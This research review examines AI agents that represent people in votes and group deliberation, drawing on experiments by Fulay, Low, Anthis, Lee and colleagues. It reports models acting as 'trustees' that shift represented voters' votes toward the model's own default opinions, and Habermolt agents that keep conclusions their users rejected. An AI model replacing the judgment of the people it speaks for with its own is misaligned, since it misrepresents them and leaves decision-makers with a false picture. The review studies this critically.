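The trustee did not choose a vote directly. The model estimated how good each outcome would be for the voter, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a formula turned those scores into a vote. In the simpler of two methods, the model gave "yes" and "no" a short-term score and a long-term score each. If the long-term weight is a number between 0 and 1, then:

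value of an option = (1 − long-term weight) × short-term score + long-term weight × long-term score

The trustee votes yes if "yes" has the higher value, and otherwise votes no.

Suppose the model scores "yes" at 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and "no" at 70 and 50. With a long-term weight of 0.25, "yes" is worth 50 and "no" is worth 65, so the trustee votes no. With a weight of 0.75, "yes" is worth 70 and "no" is worth 55, so it votes yes. The vote changes when the weight passes 0.5, where both options are worth 60. The model's beliefs about the voter are the same throughout, so whoever sets the weight decides the vote. In this experiment, the voters had no say in the weight.

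The second method divides the next thirty years into six five-year periods, with a score for each. It multiplies the second period's score by a discount factor between 0 and 1, the third by the factor squared, and so on, then adds the results. With a factor of 0.5, the first five years carry about half the total weight and the last five less than 2%. With a factor of 1, all six periods count equally.

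A "long-term" trustee therefore means something different in each method. At the most long-term setting, the first method gives the short term no weight, while the second still gives the first five years a sixth of the weight. Fulay and colleagues averaged the two methods in their main results. They also used α for both settings, although a high α gives more weight to the short term in the first formula and to the long term in the second.

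### Movement towards the model default

On contested policies, every model voted in line with its own default more often when acting as a long-term trustee than as a delegate. The figures for groups of voters are averages across the four models.

| Contested policies | Delegate votes matching the default | Long-term trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
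| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters | 19% | about 62% |
| Independent voters | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Republicans account for all of the average increase. They were 36 of the 100 voters, so their 43-point rise adds about 15 points to the overall figure, slightly more than the total rise of about 14. The figure for Democrats fell slightly. The gap between the parties was 73 points when the models acted as delegates, but only 24 when they acted as trustees. A decision-maker who heard only from the trustees would conclude that Americans mostly agree about these policies.

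The votes on immigration show how this could mislead. Averaged over the four models, 59% of the delegates' votes and 92% of the trustees' votes favoured more immigration. Fulay and colleagues consider the delegates' figure a fair reflection of divided American opinion.

Trustees also agreed with experts more than delegates did on the five consensus policies. Agreement rose from 68% to 87% when the AI represented Republican voters, and from 79% to 88% when it represented low-income voters. Support for limits on carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100% across all the voters represented.

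These gains were less consistent than the movement on contested policies. Claude Sonnet's agreement with experts rose by 17 points, but Claude Haiku's rose by only 4 and GPT-4o mini's fell. Averaging the paper's per-policy results suggests that GPT-4o's agreement rose from about 87% to 91%. Delegates already agreed with experts on most of these votes, so they had less room to improve. Even so, GPT-4o moved about 20 points towards its default where experts disagree and about 4 points towards the experts where they agree, which is a poor result for a voter who wanted expert judgment.

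When proposals were worded in opposite ways, the smaller models sometimes supported both versions for the same voters. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini judged that a universal pension would be better for every voter, but also that making people earn their own pensions would be better for 81% of them. Claude Haiku recommended allowing genetically modified food on behalf of every voter, and banning it on behalf of 86%. Fulay and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o mini could not estimate benefits reliably. The two larger models were more consistent. On healthcare, immigration, pensions and housing for homeless people, both moved towards their defaults whichever way the proposal was worded, so a tendency to agree with any proposal can't explain their results.

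### Two Republicans whose votes changed

Margaret Anne Thompson, one of the invented voters, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a universal pension because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored "yes" at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, and "no" at 50 and 40. The vote changed because the researchers asked what would benefit her instead of how she would vote. Greater concern for her future did not change it, since "yes" wins however much weight the long term gets. The trustee's explanation covers her medical costs and her family's finances but leaves out self-reliance.

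The weight did matter for Maria, a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored "yes" 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and "no" 75 and 50, so her vote changes when the long-term weight passes one half, as in the example above. Claude noted that a "no" vote fits her belief in individual responsibility, but that belief was only one consideration behind a score, so a change in the weight could override it.

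Neither trustee was correcting a factual mistake. Margaret presumably knows that a pension would bring her money, and she objects anyway. After long reflection, she might decide that accepting a pension is compatible with self-reliance, or she might oppose it more firmly. The trustee prompts were about her "overall well-being" or how far the policy would benefit her, not what she would decide on reflection, so the experiment tests an advocate that reports a person's best interests.

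Fulay and colleagues mention Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as a related idea. Their results give some reason to expect that a model would drift in the same way if it tried to predict a person's idealized objection, but they don't show that it would. A biography contains little evidence of what Margaret would believe after a year of reflection, so the model would have to guess. Researchers could test this cheaply by adding a third prompt to the experiment, which cost about $500 in model provider fees.

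Fulay and colleagues also connect delegates with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On this view, a delegate may put a person's wish for agreement over her interest in the truth. That is a good reason for an adviser to be honest with Margaret, but a much weaker one for an advocate to change her vote.

### Better judgment or the model's own opinion

Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off in which trustees may make better decisions where experts agree but risk bias and paternalism where experts disagree. The experiment can't fully separate judgment from bias, because the AIs' default answers already matched the experts on the five consensus policies. An AI that ignored every biography and repeated its default would have scored almost perfectly on those policies.

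A better test would use questions on which experts agree but the model's default is wrong. A trustee with good judgment would agree with the experts, while a biased one would keep its default. Such questions may be hard to find, since models learn from much of what experts have written.

Agreement with experts is also an imperfect measure of a trustee's loyalty. Economists who favour free trade usually mean that it benefits a country as a whole, and a worker whose factory depends on a tariff may still lose. Seventeen of the 100 invented voters worked in production, transport or similar jobs, yet Claude Sonnet, as a trustee, opposed higher tariffs for 99% of the 100. Its answers may rest on a judgment that, for nearly every voter, lower prices would outweigh the risk to their job, or on a general view about trade applied without considering who would lose from it.

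A trustee that supports universal healthcare, pensions and a higher minimum wage for poorer voters may be right about their finances, since all three policies could help people on low incomes. But the same reasoning suggests that some rich voters would be worse off, because they would pay more tax for services they don't need. Six of the voters earned more than $200,000, yet all four trustees supported universal healthcare for at least 96% of the 100 voters, and three supported it for everyone. GPT-4o also judged that free or subsidized housing for homeless people would be better for all 100, although at least 94 of them owned a home, rented one or lived with family.

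A wealthy homeowner might benefit from living in a city with fewer people on the streets. The models may also have answered a question about the voter as if it were about society, like the question in the default prompt. Requiring a trustee to list who would lose from each policy might help show which explanation is right.

Trustees sometimes departed from their defaults. When Claude Haiku spoke for nobody, it opposed letting employers and colleges consider race and gender. As a trustee, it judged that allowing this would be better for 74% of the voters, in a group that included 54 women and 34 people who weren't white, as one would expect if it was considering the individuals. The results therefore fit a mixture of real assessment and default opinion, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

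The mixture matters more when many people use the same model. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of trustees could give model providers a lot of power over decisions. This could happen without anyone intending it, and each trustee's report would still look like an independent judgment about one person. Fulay and colleagues argue that a system should tell people when it uses its own judgment in place of theirs.

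### Whether the delegates were accurate

The Republican results also depend on the starting figure of 19%, which nobody can verify using invented voters. If real Republicans agree with the models' liberal defaults more often than that, the delegates caricatured them, and part of the trustees' shift may have corrected the caricature.

Research on real people gives some grounds for suspicion. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) asked people and AI versions of them about regulating prices. Conservatives were less supportive in both groups, but the link between ideology and opinion was stronger among the AI versions. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had Claude and Llama, Meta's model, reproduce the votes of people who answered US national election surveys in 2012, 2016 and 2020. Both models exaggerated the differences between men and women and between people with more and less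 education. Claude's error for the whole population never exceeded 3.1 points, but it reached 10.8 for some large groups. Claude also gave the same answer on all five attempts for more than 99% of respondents, so asking it again would not have revealed its mistakes.

A delegate's accuracy can also depend on whom it represents. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), models predicted the preferences of liberal and more educated participants better than those of others, though the chapter cites other research in which models predicted different groups better. Delegates can also become less accurate when they talk to one another. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with assigned political positions moved towards the model's own leanings during a debate. A delegate may therefore misrepresent a person even when it isn't trying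 to improve her opinion.

### Tests with real people

Fulay and colleagues published their paper in conference proceedings in March 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated its trustee condition with newer models or real voters since. The lack of a follow-up matters because the larger models showed bigger gaps between delegate and trustee on contested policies. Fulay and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at representing different voters as delegates, or may have stronger biases. Newer models would be better delegates in the first case and worse trustees in the second.

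*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which thirty students voted on ten shareholder proposals, then each trained an agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, to vote as they would. The agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. Two agents matched their students on all ten proposals. One of these students had told her agent to ask the questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other had told his to challenge his answers. Such questioning is a promising way to train an advocate, but a class of thirty is too small to prove that it works.

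The class also found that students often didn't know what they thought. One agent inferred that its student wanted companies to be transparent but did not want to restrict them, which he had never said but agreed with when he read it. At other times the students felt that Claude was doing their thinking for them. An agent in that position has to interpret a person's values "without quietly replacing them with its own". Because that student could read what his agent had inferred, he had a chance to stop it from replacing his values, which none of the invented voters had.

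*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tested something between a delegate and a trustee. Google's Gemini recommended a party to each of 6,022 people who had answered a German election survey, based on the policies they favoured and the issues they cared about most. Gemini supplied knowledge about the parties but did not decide what was good for the voters, so its recommendation resembles an informed opinion more than a best-interests judgment. For just under 70% of voters, Gemini chose the same party as a formula that used experts' ratings of party positions and gave more weight to the issues each voter cared about. The paper suggests that some differences may arise because Gemini places the parties differently from the experts, or because its training data covers some parties more than others. An AI's factual errors can change the result even when it keeps to a person's own aims.

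None of these studies compares an AI's forecast with what a person thinks after reflection. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) came closer by using deliberative polls, such as America in One Room, as a standard. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and gave their opinions before and after. Some discussed one of twelve policy topics, which covered 65 proposals in all, while a control group talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the earlier polls.

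Talking about policy with a model tended to move average opinion in the same direction as deliberation, while talking about travel did not. Unlike the polls, the conversations did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The six models had very similar effects, so switching to another company's model might do little to protect someone from a shared bias. Hewitt and colleagues measured how models influence people who can reply, so their results provide little evidence about how well a model would speak for someone who is absent.

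Their approach could still be adapted to test an advocate. Before a deliberative poll, researchers could give a model each participant's opinions and ask it to predict that person's opinions afterwards. They would compare each forecast with the person's later answer, and with a guess that the person would not change their mind. They could also check whether the errors leaned towards the model default, and whether they did so more for Republicans than for Democrats.

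## Two trials of AI representatives in group deliberation

Fulay and colleagues' models voted alone, so nobody argued with them. An advocate in a meeting hears other people's arguments and may have to respond while the person it represents is away. In 2026, Low and colleagues put AI agents in roughly that position on their Habermolt platform, as did Anthis and colleagues in their budget discussions. Both teams needed some idea of what it means for an agent to represent an absent person well, which an earlier paper had defined mathematically.

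### When a representative counts as faithful

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a group decision as a series of steps. At each step, the participants see the current state of the discussion and respond. A mechanism, such as a mediator or a voting rule, then turns their responses into the next state. The last state is the outcome, and each participant's preferences determine their payoff for every possible outcome.

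The obvious requirement is that a representative should say what the person would have said in every situation. Jarrett and colleagues think this asks too much, because people's style and phrasing often make no difference to the result. It can also miss something, because small errors may grow as a discussion goes on. They compare payoffs instead:

representation gap = the difference between the payoffs participants can expect when the person takes part and when the representative does

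They take the largest gap across a chosen set of mechanisms and payoffs. A representative is perfectly faithful if the gap is zero. The group does not have to reach an identical decision, as long as the results are worth the same to the participants on average.

To see whether models could meet this standard, Jarrett and colleagues used records of 1,662 discussions in the United Kingdom. In each, three to five people gave opinions on a political question, a language model drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticized the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers trained other models to write each person's criticism, using that person's opinion on the question and what they had written about other questions. When these models wrote the criticisms for one participant or for all of them, payoffs fell little or not at all. However, a model estimated the payoffs, and no participant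 judged the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues intend such representatives for simulations and do not recommend using them to replace people in real decisions.

By their standard, a representative should repeat a person's mistakes. The models learned to imitate people, including their biases, so a faithful representative of the resident would keep claiming that the hospital is an hour away for as long as she would. It has to predict how she would react to a draft she hasn't seen, but not how she would react if she were wiser.

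### An objection that changes no outcome

In one of the discussions, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The larger trained model included this warning when it wrote the participant's criticism of the draft, while the smaller one agreed with the draft and praised its nuance. The definition counts both models as faithful if the final statement would have been equally acceptable to everyone whichever model wrote the criticism.

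This could happen often to people in a minority. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that their mediator tended to disregard outlying criticisms. Suppose the resident is the only one of five participants who objects to closing the clinic, and a similar mediator advises the health board. The board will close the clinic whatever her advocate says, so an advocate that says nothing would pass the test. But her objection would go unrecorded, and that harm, like McCoy's, does not depend on the outcome.

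A researcher could repair the definition in two ways. One is to count the meeting's written minutes as part of the outcome and give the resident a payoff for appearing in them. The other is to include mechanisms that respond to a lone critic, so that the missing objection changes the result under at least one mechanism. Either repair works only if someone has already decided that lone objections matter.

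### How Habermolt represents its users

On Habermolt, a user first chats with an agent, which asks one question at a time and saves what it learns about her values in a text document that serves as its memory. She also sets how often the agent looks for new deliberations. When it finds one, it joins if it judges that it has enough information about her, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences in her name. She may not know that the deliberation exists. She can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, and it then interviews her about the topic before joining.

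The agents can read one another's opinions and propose statements that the whole group might accept. Each agent ranks the proposals, and the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares them in pairs, picks a winner. When an agent adds a proposal, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the other agents next check in. Until then, the resident's ballot may give moderate support to a statement she would detest.

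The user can later edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any proposal the agent wrote, and the platform then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows her one recent action that a language model flagged as likely to misrepresent her.

Low and colleagues also publish the agents' instructions. An agent must express its user's opinion rather than its own, and must admit that it has no clear position if the memory gives no clear signal. It must open with a clear claim and avoid "however" and other hedges. The ban is meant to prevent bland, two-sided answers, but many objections come with conditions. If the resident opposes the closure but would reconsider if the board paid for home visits, an agent that follows this rule may report only the opposition.

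The winning statement is a poor place to look for dissent. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a winning statement and found that statements close to every participant's view tended to be vague, while specific ones lost some participants' support. Language models scored the statements using the agents' profiles and opinions, so the comparison does not show which statements the users would have recognized as their own.

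### Opinions written while the user is away

By the time of the report, Habermolt's 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Low and colleagues measured how closely opinions in the same deliberation resembled each other, but did not directly measure how accurate they were. They used cosine similarity, a score that approaches 1 as two texts become more alike. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had what Low and colleagues call a substantial memory of their users, though the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

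Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747. Low and colleagues therefore doubt that one model's tendencies explain the similarity. They suggest that models may fill gaps in their information about a user with their own views, as Fulay and colleagues' trustees seemed to do. Longer memories did not reduce the similarity, and agents that had them gave opinions slightly more like the others' (a correlation of only 0.15).

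The comparison with interviews is weaker than it looks because it includes 766 opinions that agents wrote on their own but only 33 that followed an interview. Low and colleagues argue that differences between the users could not explain the whole gap, but nobody assigned users to interviews at random. People who choose to spend time talking about a topic may hold more unusual views on it. A better test would have an agent write an opinion from memory, then interview the same user and compare the two versions. This would also show whether the first version was wrong. Similarity between opinions can't show that, because two neighbours may agree.

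### How users corrected their agents

Of the 91 users whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so it would be a mistake to record their silence as approval, just as it would be with Nixon's silence at his trial.

Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which users told their agents what was wrong. About half followed an email from the researchers flagging risky actions for users to check, so those exchanges show what people do when prompted. Some users thought the agent had put their view too strongly. One changed "essential" infrastructure to "supporting", and another changed "always" to "generally" and added an exception for national security. The ban on hedging may have caused some of this overstatement, though Low and colleagues did not test that. Other users wanted the agent to add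 a consideration it had left out, and one could not understand the jargon in an opinion written for them.

In nine of the exchanges, the user saved a new version, and in two of those the user added whole sentences by hand. In the other three, the user gave up. One of these three users had objected to an opinion favouring world government by pointing out that central planning failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the historical point in its new draft but still recommended world government.

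That agent kept a conclusion after an argument for it failed, which is sometimes right. For example, the resident still objects to the closure after learning the true journey time, because nobody consulted the village. But the Habermolt user raised the Soviet example to reject the conclusion. An advocate has to know which of a person's reasons support her position before it can tell what should change when one of them fails.

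Corrections are also limited because editing the agent's memory changes what it writes next but not the opinions it has already submitted elsewhere. The more an agent submits, the more old mistakes its user has to find. The platform has no way to distinguish a corrected error from a change of mind, so Low and colleagues suggest asking the user. If the agent got her objection wrong, the record should show that she never held the one it submitted. If she changed her mind, the record should show both views and when she held each.

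### Longer and less cooperative arguments

The agents in Anthis and colleagues' experiments talk to one another, whereas Habermolt's only write and rank statements. The researchers began with 1,000 simulated discussions in which agents, each speaking for an invented person, drafted rules for groups of AI agents that work together with little human direction. A discussion could last twenty rounds, but every one ended after the fifth, the earliest point allowed, because the agents already agreed. A model playing each invented person then checked the resulting policies for the rule that person most wanted. It found the rule in 90% of policies from the person's own group and in 69% of policies from groups where no agent had represented them.

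Agents that agree this easily are not much use for studying dissent, so the researchers gave them a budget to divide. In each of 5,947 further discussions, five agents running on different models allocated 100% of a budget among four priorities for AI policy, such as limits on government surveillance and payment for personal data. Another model, the Policy Writer, revised the budget after each round. Anthis and colleagues measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its invented principal wanted:

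similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives each priority 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

The researchers randomly varied the instructions that the invented people gave their agents. Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state the percentages they wanted. They also had more influence if they spoke later in a round or ran on Claude Opus 5. Whether an agent argued analytically or appealed to emotion made no significant difference.

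A follow-up with 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, estimated the size of these effects. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points of similarity, and each step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness added 0.34. If those rates hold across the whole range, going from 5 words to 100 adds about 3.4 points, and going from the most cooperative setting to the least adds about 3.1. Length or stubbornness could therefore matter about half as much as having a representative at all, since the budgets of groups that included the person's agent were 6.2 points closer to the person's wishes than those of groups that did not.

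This raises a problem for Jarrett and colleagues' definition. If the resident is shy and gives way easily, an advocate that argues harder than she would gets her a better result than she would have got, so the definition counts it as unfaithful. An advocate that copies her manner counts as faithful but leaves her at the same disadvantage. Most people would probably want an advocate to express their opinions without their shyness. But if everyone asks for a long-winded, stubborn agent, nobody gains an advantage and the discussion gets worse. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak.

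### What the participants preferred

The 746 people in Anthis and colleagues' study each tried three ways of making a budget, in random order and on different topics. In direct discussion, the person argued with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent interviewed the person and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, using that interview and mock interviews with invented people.

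On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, their own agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. According to the paper's summary, the agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The satisfaction figure depends on the measure. The differences below are in standard deviations, and the last column shows the agent's gain as a share of the gain from direct discussion.

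| Measure | Own agent compared with single AI | Direct discussion compared with single AI | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | +0.26 | +0.38 | 68% |
| Ratings of all three processes at the end | +0.33 | +0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during each process | +0.08 | +0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | +0.25 | +0.30 | 82% |

The fairness result is more encouraging, since people did not rate direct discussion significantly fairer than using an agent. But they still preferred to take part themselves, and doubts about accuracy do not seem to explain why. Participants generally said that their agents had represented them accurately, and those answers explained almost none of the remaining gap in satisfaction. Some people may value being there. One participant wrote of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". People's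 judgments of accuracy can also be unreliable if the agent has influenced what they think.

Other participants were glad to be represented, and some found it hard to keep up with the AI agents in direct discussion. The study did not include a discussion among humans, but when asked to compare one with an agent, people split about evenly.

Anthis and colleagues also report that people preferred representatives that argued more assertively. They inferred this by giving each person's agent a random score for cooperativeness, not by asking people to choose a representative. People with less cooperative agents favoured using an agent over direct discussion more than others did. They also tended to rate the single AI higher relative to direct discussion, although their agent took part in neither, so the effect may not come entirely from how the agent behaved. However, participants' complaints also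 suggest that they wanted assertive agents, with one saying they felt their agent had been "steamrolled".

### Conceding a point in the principal's absence

A person who says their agent was steamrolled thinks it gave up something it should have defended. But an agent that never conceded would misrepresent them too, because people give up positions when they hear good arguments. In Anthis and colleagues' study, people's own preferred budgets shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent spoke for them, and by 15.4 after direct discussion. Some of this shift may reflect inconsistent answers, since no group answered twice without a discussion in between. Still, some participants probably ended up disagreeing with what they had told their agent at the start.

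Suppose someone at the health board's meeting shows that the resident's journey would take 25 minutes. Her advocate could forecast her informed objection by replying that she would probably drop her complaint about the journey but still objects to the lack of consultation. It could make a much bolder forecast, of her idealized objection, by saying that she would accept the closure in return for home visits. If the advocate instead said that the board had made a fair point and declared its own support for the plan, it would be replacing her judgment with its own rather than predicting hers.

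Anthis and colleagues' instructions to the agents allow for this distinction. An agent must never attribute to a person a view they did not express, or accept or reject a proposal for them. If the discussion disproves a person's reason, the agent may change how it represents them, but it must present the change as something they might think, not something they have decided. It must also consider whether that person changes their mind easily.

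Other parts of the same instructions conflict with these rules. They tell the agent to adjust its position whenever someone gives a good reason against it, so whether it adjusts depends on what the agent itself finds convincing. They also tell it to follow its cooperativeness score. An agent with a score of 10 might openly change its position, while one with a score of 1 should concede only to an objectively stronger argument. The researchers assigned these scores at random, so the scores are unrelated to how readily a participant would change their mind. Two people with the same opinions and temperament could have had agents that conceded very different amounts, so at least some of the concessions were not predictions about the principal.

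The process also made it hard to keep a forecast separate from a decision. Most of the agents' messages were supposed to be 5 to 15 words long, which left little room to explain that a person might accept a proposal on certain conditions. The Policy Writer issued a final budget after three rounds without needing any principal's approval. An agent without authority to accept a proposal could still help settle the budget by saying that its principal would probably be content.

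A concession may also be a bargain. The resident might agree to shorter opening hours to keep the clinic open while still thinking shorter hours are a bad idea. Her advocate would be wrong to report that she had changed her mind. It would also be wrong to make the deal without asking her, for much the same reason that a lawyer can't settle a case without the client's consent.

Researchers could measure how often agents concede because they predict their principals would, and how often they merely give in. One test would replay the same argument to agents that represent the same person but have different cooperativeness scores or run on different models. If one concedes and another does not, something other than the person explains the difference. A second test would compare each agent's concessions with how its principal's own budget changed. Principals who watched their agents concede might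 follow them, which would bias the comparison, so some principals should read only the other side's arguments before answering.

Anthis and colleagues asked participants whether an agent should defend their opinions or adapt them as new information came up, and whether their own agent had adapted more than they would have. They also asked how important it was that agents change their minds only when the people they represent would. The paper does not discuss the answers in its account of the findings. Even if participants rated this last condition as very important, an agent could meet it only as well as it could predict when the person would change their mind.

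### What people tell their own agent

An agent's predictions also depend on what its principal has told it, and she may have reasons to hold something back. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analysed this with game theory. Two people, Alice and Bob, must make a joint decision, and each decides how much to reveal to an AI representative. Their preferences are points on a line, and so is the model's default. In the model:

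position the agent expresses = weight × the person's true position + (1 − weight) × the model's default

joint decision = the average of the two agents' positions

a person's loss = (true position − joint decision)² + the cost of explaining herself

The weight rises from 0 to 1 as a person reveals more, but each further detail takes more effort to explain, and complete disclosure would take infinite effort. So nobody reveals everything, and the default always fills in part of what they leave out.

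How much people reveal depends on who else is taking part. Suppose the default is 0 and Alice and Bob both want 3. With the cost and weight functions that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, each reveals only two thirds of the way to full disclosure, because each relies partly on the other to make their shared case. Both agents express a position of 2, so the decision is 2, although both people want 3. If Bob wants −3 instead, each reveals more, eight ninths of the way, to stop the other from pulling the decision away. The decision is then 0, halfway between what they want.

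If real people behaved like this, opponents would describe their views to their agents more fully than allies would. Villagers who all strongly object to losing the clinic might each leave the explaining to their neighbours, and the board would hear a milder objection than any of them holds. But Chen and colleagues modelled only two people and one issue, assumed that each person knows what the other wants, and did not test the model on anyone.

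It also covers only withholding, meaning Alice can say less than she thinks but cannot lie. If she could lie, averaging would give her a reason to. Suppose she wants a clinic to get 60% of a budget and Bob wants it to get 20%. With honest agents, the average is 40%. If Alice tells her agent she wants 100%, the average rises to the 60% she actually wants, unless Bob lowers his figure in response.

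Exaggeration worked less well in Anthis and colleagues' discussions, where a model read arguments and then wrote the budget, rather than averaging numbers. Some of the invented people told their agents what they really wanted and asked them to demand more. These agents had more influence than agents that gave no numbers, but less than agents that stated the true figures. In the follow-up with Gemini models, honest and exaggerated numbers did about equally well. Because these people were candid with their agents, the experiment does not show what happens when people mislead their own agents.

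A strictly honest advocate could make that more likely. If it refuses to overstate the resident's demands, and she believes the other side is overstating theirs, she can overstate them to the advocate herself. It would then pass on the inflated demand as her sincere view, and any forecast of what she would accept on reflection would be based on that demand. She would have less reason to mislead it if it kept her real limits confidential and let her choose an opening demand, which it could describe to the board as a demand without claiming that she would accept nothing less.

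## An AI that passes on a junior member's dissent

People may also need an advocate in a meeting they attend. A junior employee who thinks her seniors are about to promote the wrong person may say nothing, because the same seniors will later assess her work. If an AI raised the objection for her, the group could consider it without knowing whose it was. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) described a system that does this in *Amplifying Minority Voices* and hoped it would make people in her position feel safer. But when Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, the juniors who used it felt less safe.

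### Three seniors and one junior

The researchers put 96 Korean adults into 24 groups of four, and randomly assigned three members of each group to be seniors and one to be the junior. The groups talked in an anonymous text chat that labelled every message with the sender's rank. They had 20 minutes to choose an employee to promote and another 20 to choose a contractor. The seniors' instructions stressed the company's stability and steered them towards a safe option, while the junior's called for a bold choice with visible results. The seniors would also decide at the end whether the junior deserved a bonus, which gave the junior a reason to hide their disagreement. In fact, everyone received the same pay.

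Every group did one task without AI. For the other task, 12 groups had an AI that raised counterarguments of its own. About every eight messages, GPT-4o summarized the prevailing opinion and posted a gentle question or objection to it.

The remaining 12 groups had the same AI, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own opinion on its next turn. If no message was waiting, it posted a counterargument as before, so the seniors could not tell the two kinds of post apart. Everyone knew that the posts came from an AI, but only the junior knew that some of them expressed a person's objection.

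The table gives the juniors' average answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much they wrote.

| Juniors | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Felt they influenced the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
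| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |
| Felt mental strain | 4.42 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Felt time pressure | 3.92 | 4.50 | 4.92 |
| Messages sent | 15.0 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The first row is the study's measure of psychological safety. In the paper's statistical model, paraphrasing lowered this measure by 1.40 points compared with no AI (standard error 0.28, p < 0.001). Paraphrasing also lowered satisfaction with the process by 1.08 points and with the outcome by 0.63. Counterarguments alone raised the two satisfaction scores by 0.89 and 1.17 points and left safety almost unchanged. The seniors' ratings varied little, and groups chose the option the seniors preferred about 80% of the time.

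The loss of safety was probably larger than the table suggests, because its first column combines all 24 juniors. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that juniors in the 12 groups with only counterarguments rated their safety at 3.67 without AI, so the other 12 juniors must have averaged about 4.83. With the private channel, the rating of those other 12 fell by about 1.7 points, while the rating in the counterargument-only groups rose by 0.4, which was not statistically significant.

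Still, only 12 juniors tried each design, and each junior answered only one question about safety. The model also includes the seniors' answers, which varied about half as much, so it may make the juniors' results look more certain than they are.

### Did the juniors take part more?

Lee and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors typed about 23% more characters than without AI, in almost the same number of messages. The increase was statistically significant in the main model (p < 0.05) but not after correcting for multiple comparisons. The paper's definition also leaves unclear whether the character count includes private messages. If it does, some of the extra text may never have appeared in the group's discussion.

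The seniors in these groups also typed more, although they had no private channel. The model's estimates imply an increase of about 104 characters for each senior and 130 for each junior. One senior thought the AI had made the junior more willing to speak, because at least someone seemed to be on the junior's side. That may be true, but these groups may also have been more talkative.

The results on workload are mixed too. In the model, paraphrasing increased mental strain and time pressure, but average mental strain was the same in both AI designs, and effort and frustration changed little. Juniors described the extra work more clearly in interviews. They had to study the options, follow the discussion, and decide what to tell the group and what to tell the AI. Then they had to wait for the AI's turn, and one complained that this made it hard to get an opinion across at the right time.

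### Why paraphrasing may have backfired

Lee and colleagues attribute the result to juniors' ownership of the opinion. Seniors often ignored the AI, and one said its words carried less weight because it wasn't a person. Juniors had no personal stake in the seniors' response when the AI raised its own counterarguments, but when it presented a junior's opinion, the junior watched the seniors dismiss it and could not claim the opinion without giving up anonymity. One junior had expected the AI to win the opinion more recognition, and felt intimidated when it didn't.

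Other juniors worried about authorship. One complained that the AI had expressed an idea "too formally", and a participant asked who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. Some said they would welcome an AI that supported what they said but not one that spoke instead of them.

The ownership explanation fits the difference between the two designs, since seniors reported ignoring the AI in both. But some of the interview evidence is doubtful. Two remarks that the 2026 paper uses to explain juniors' dissatisfaction with paraphrasing closely match remarks in the 2025 report by Lee and colleagues, which covers only groups without paraphrasing. In one of them, the junior expressed relief rather than dissatisfaction, because the AI's dissent meant they were no longer the only one who disagreed.

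The seniors may also have ignored the AI's objections because of the delay, if the discussion had moved on by the time the AI posted them. The AI's inconsistency may have mattered too. It was told to question the consensus, defined as any position that at least two of the four members shared, so a junior who won over one senior could find the AI arguing against them both. Seniors did notice that the AI's position shifted with the group's, which made it less credible.

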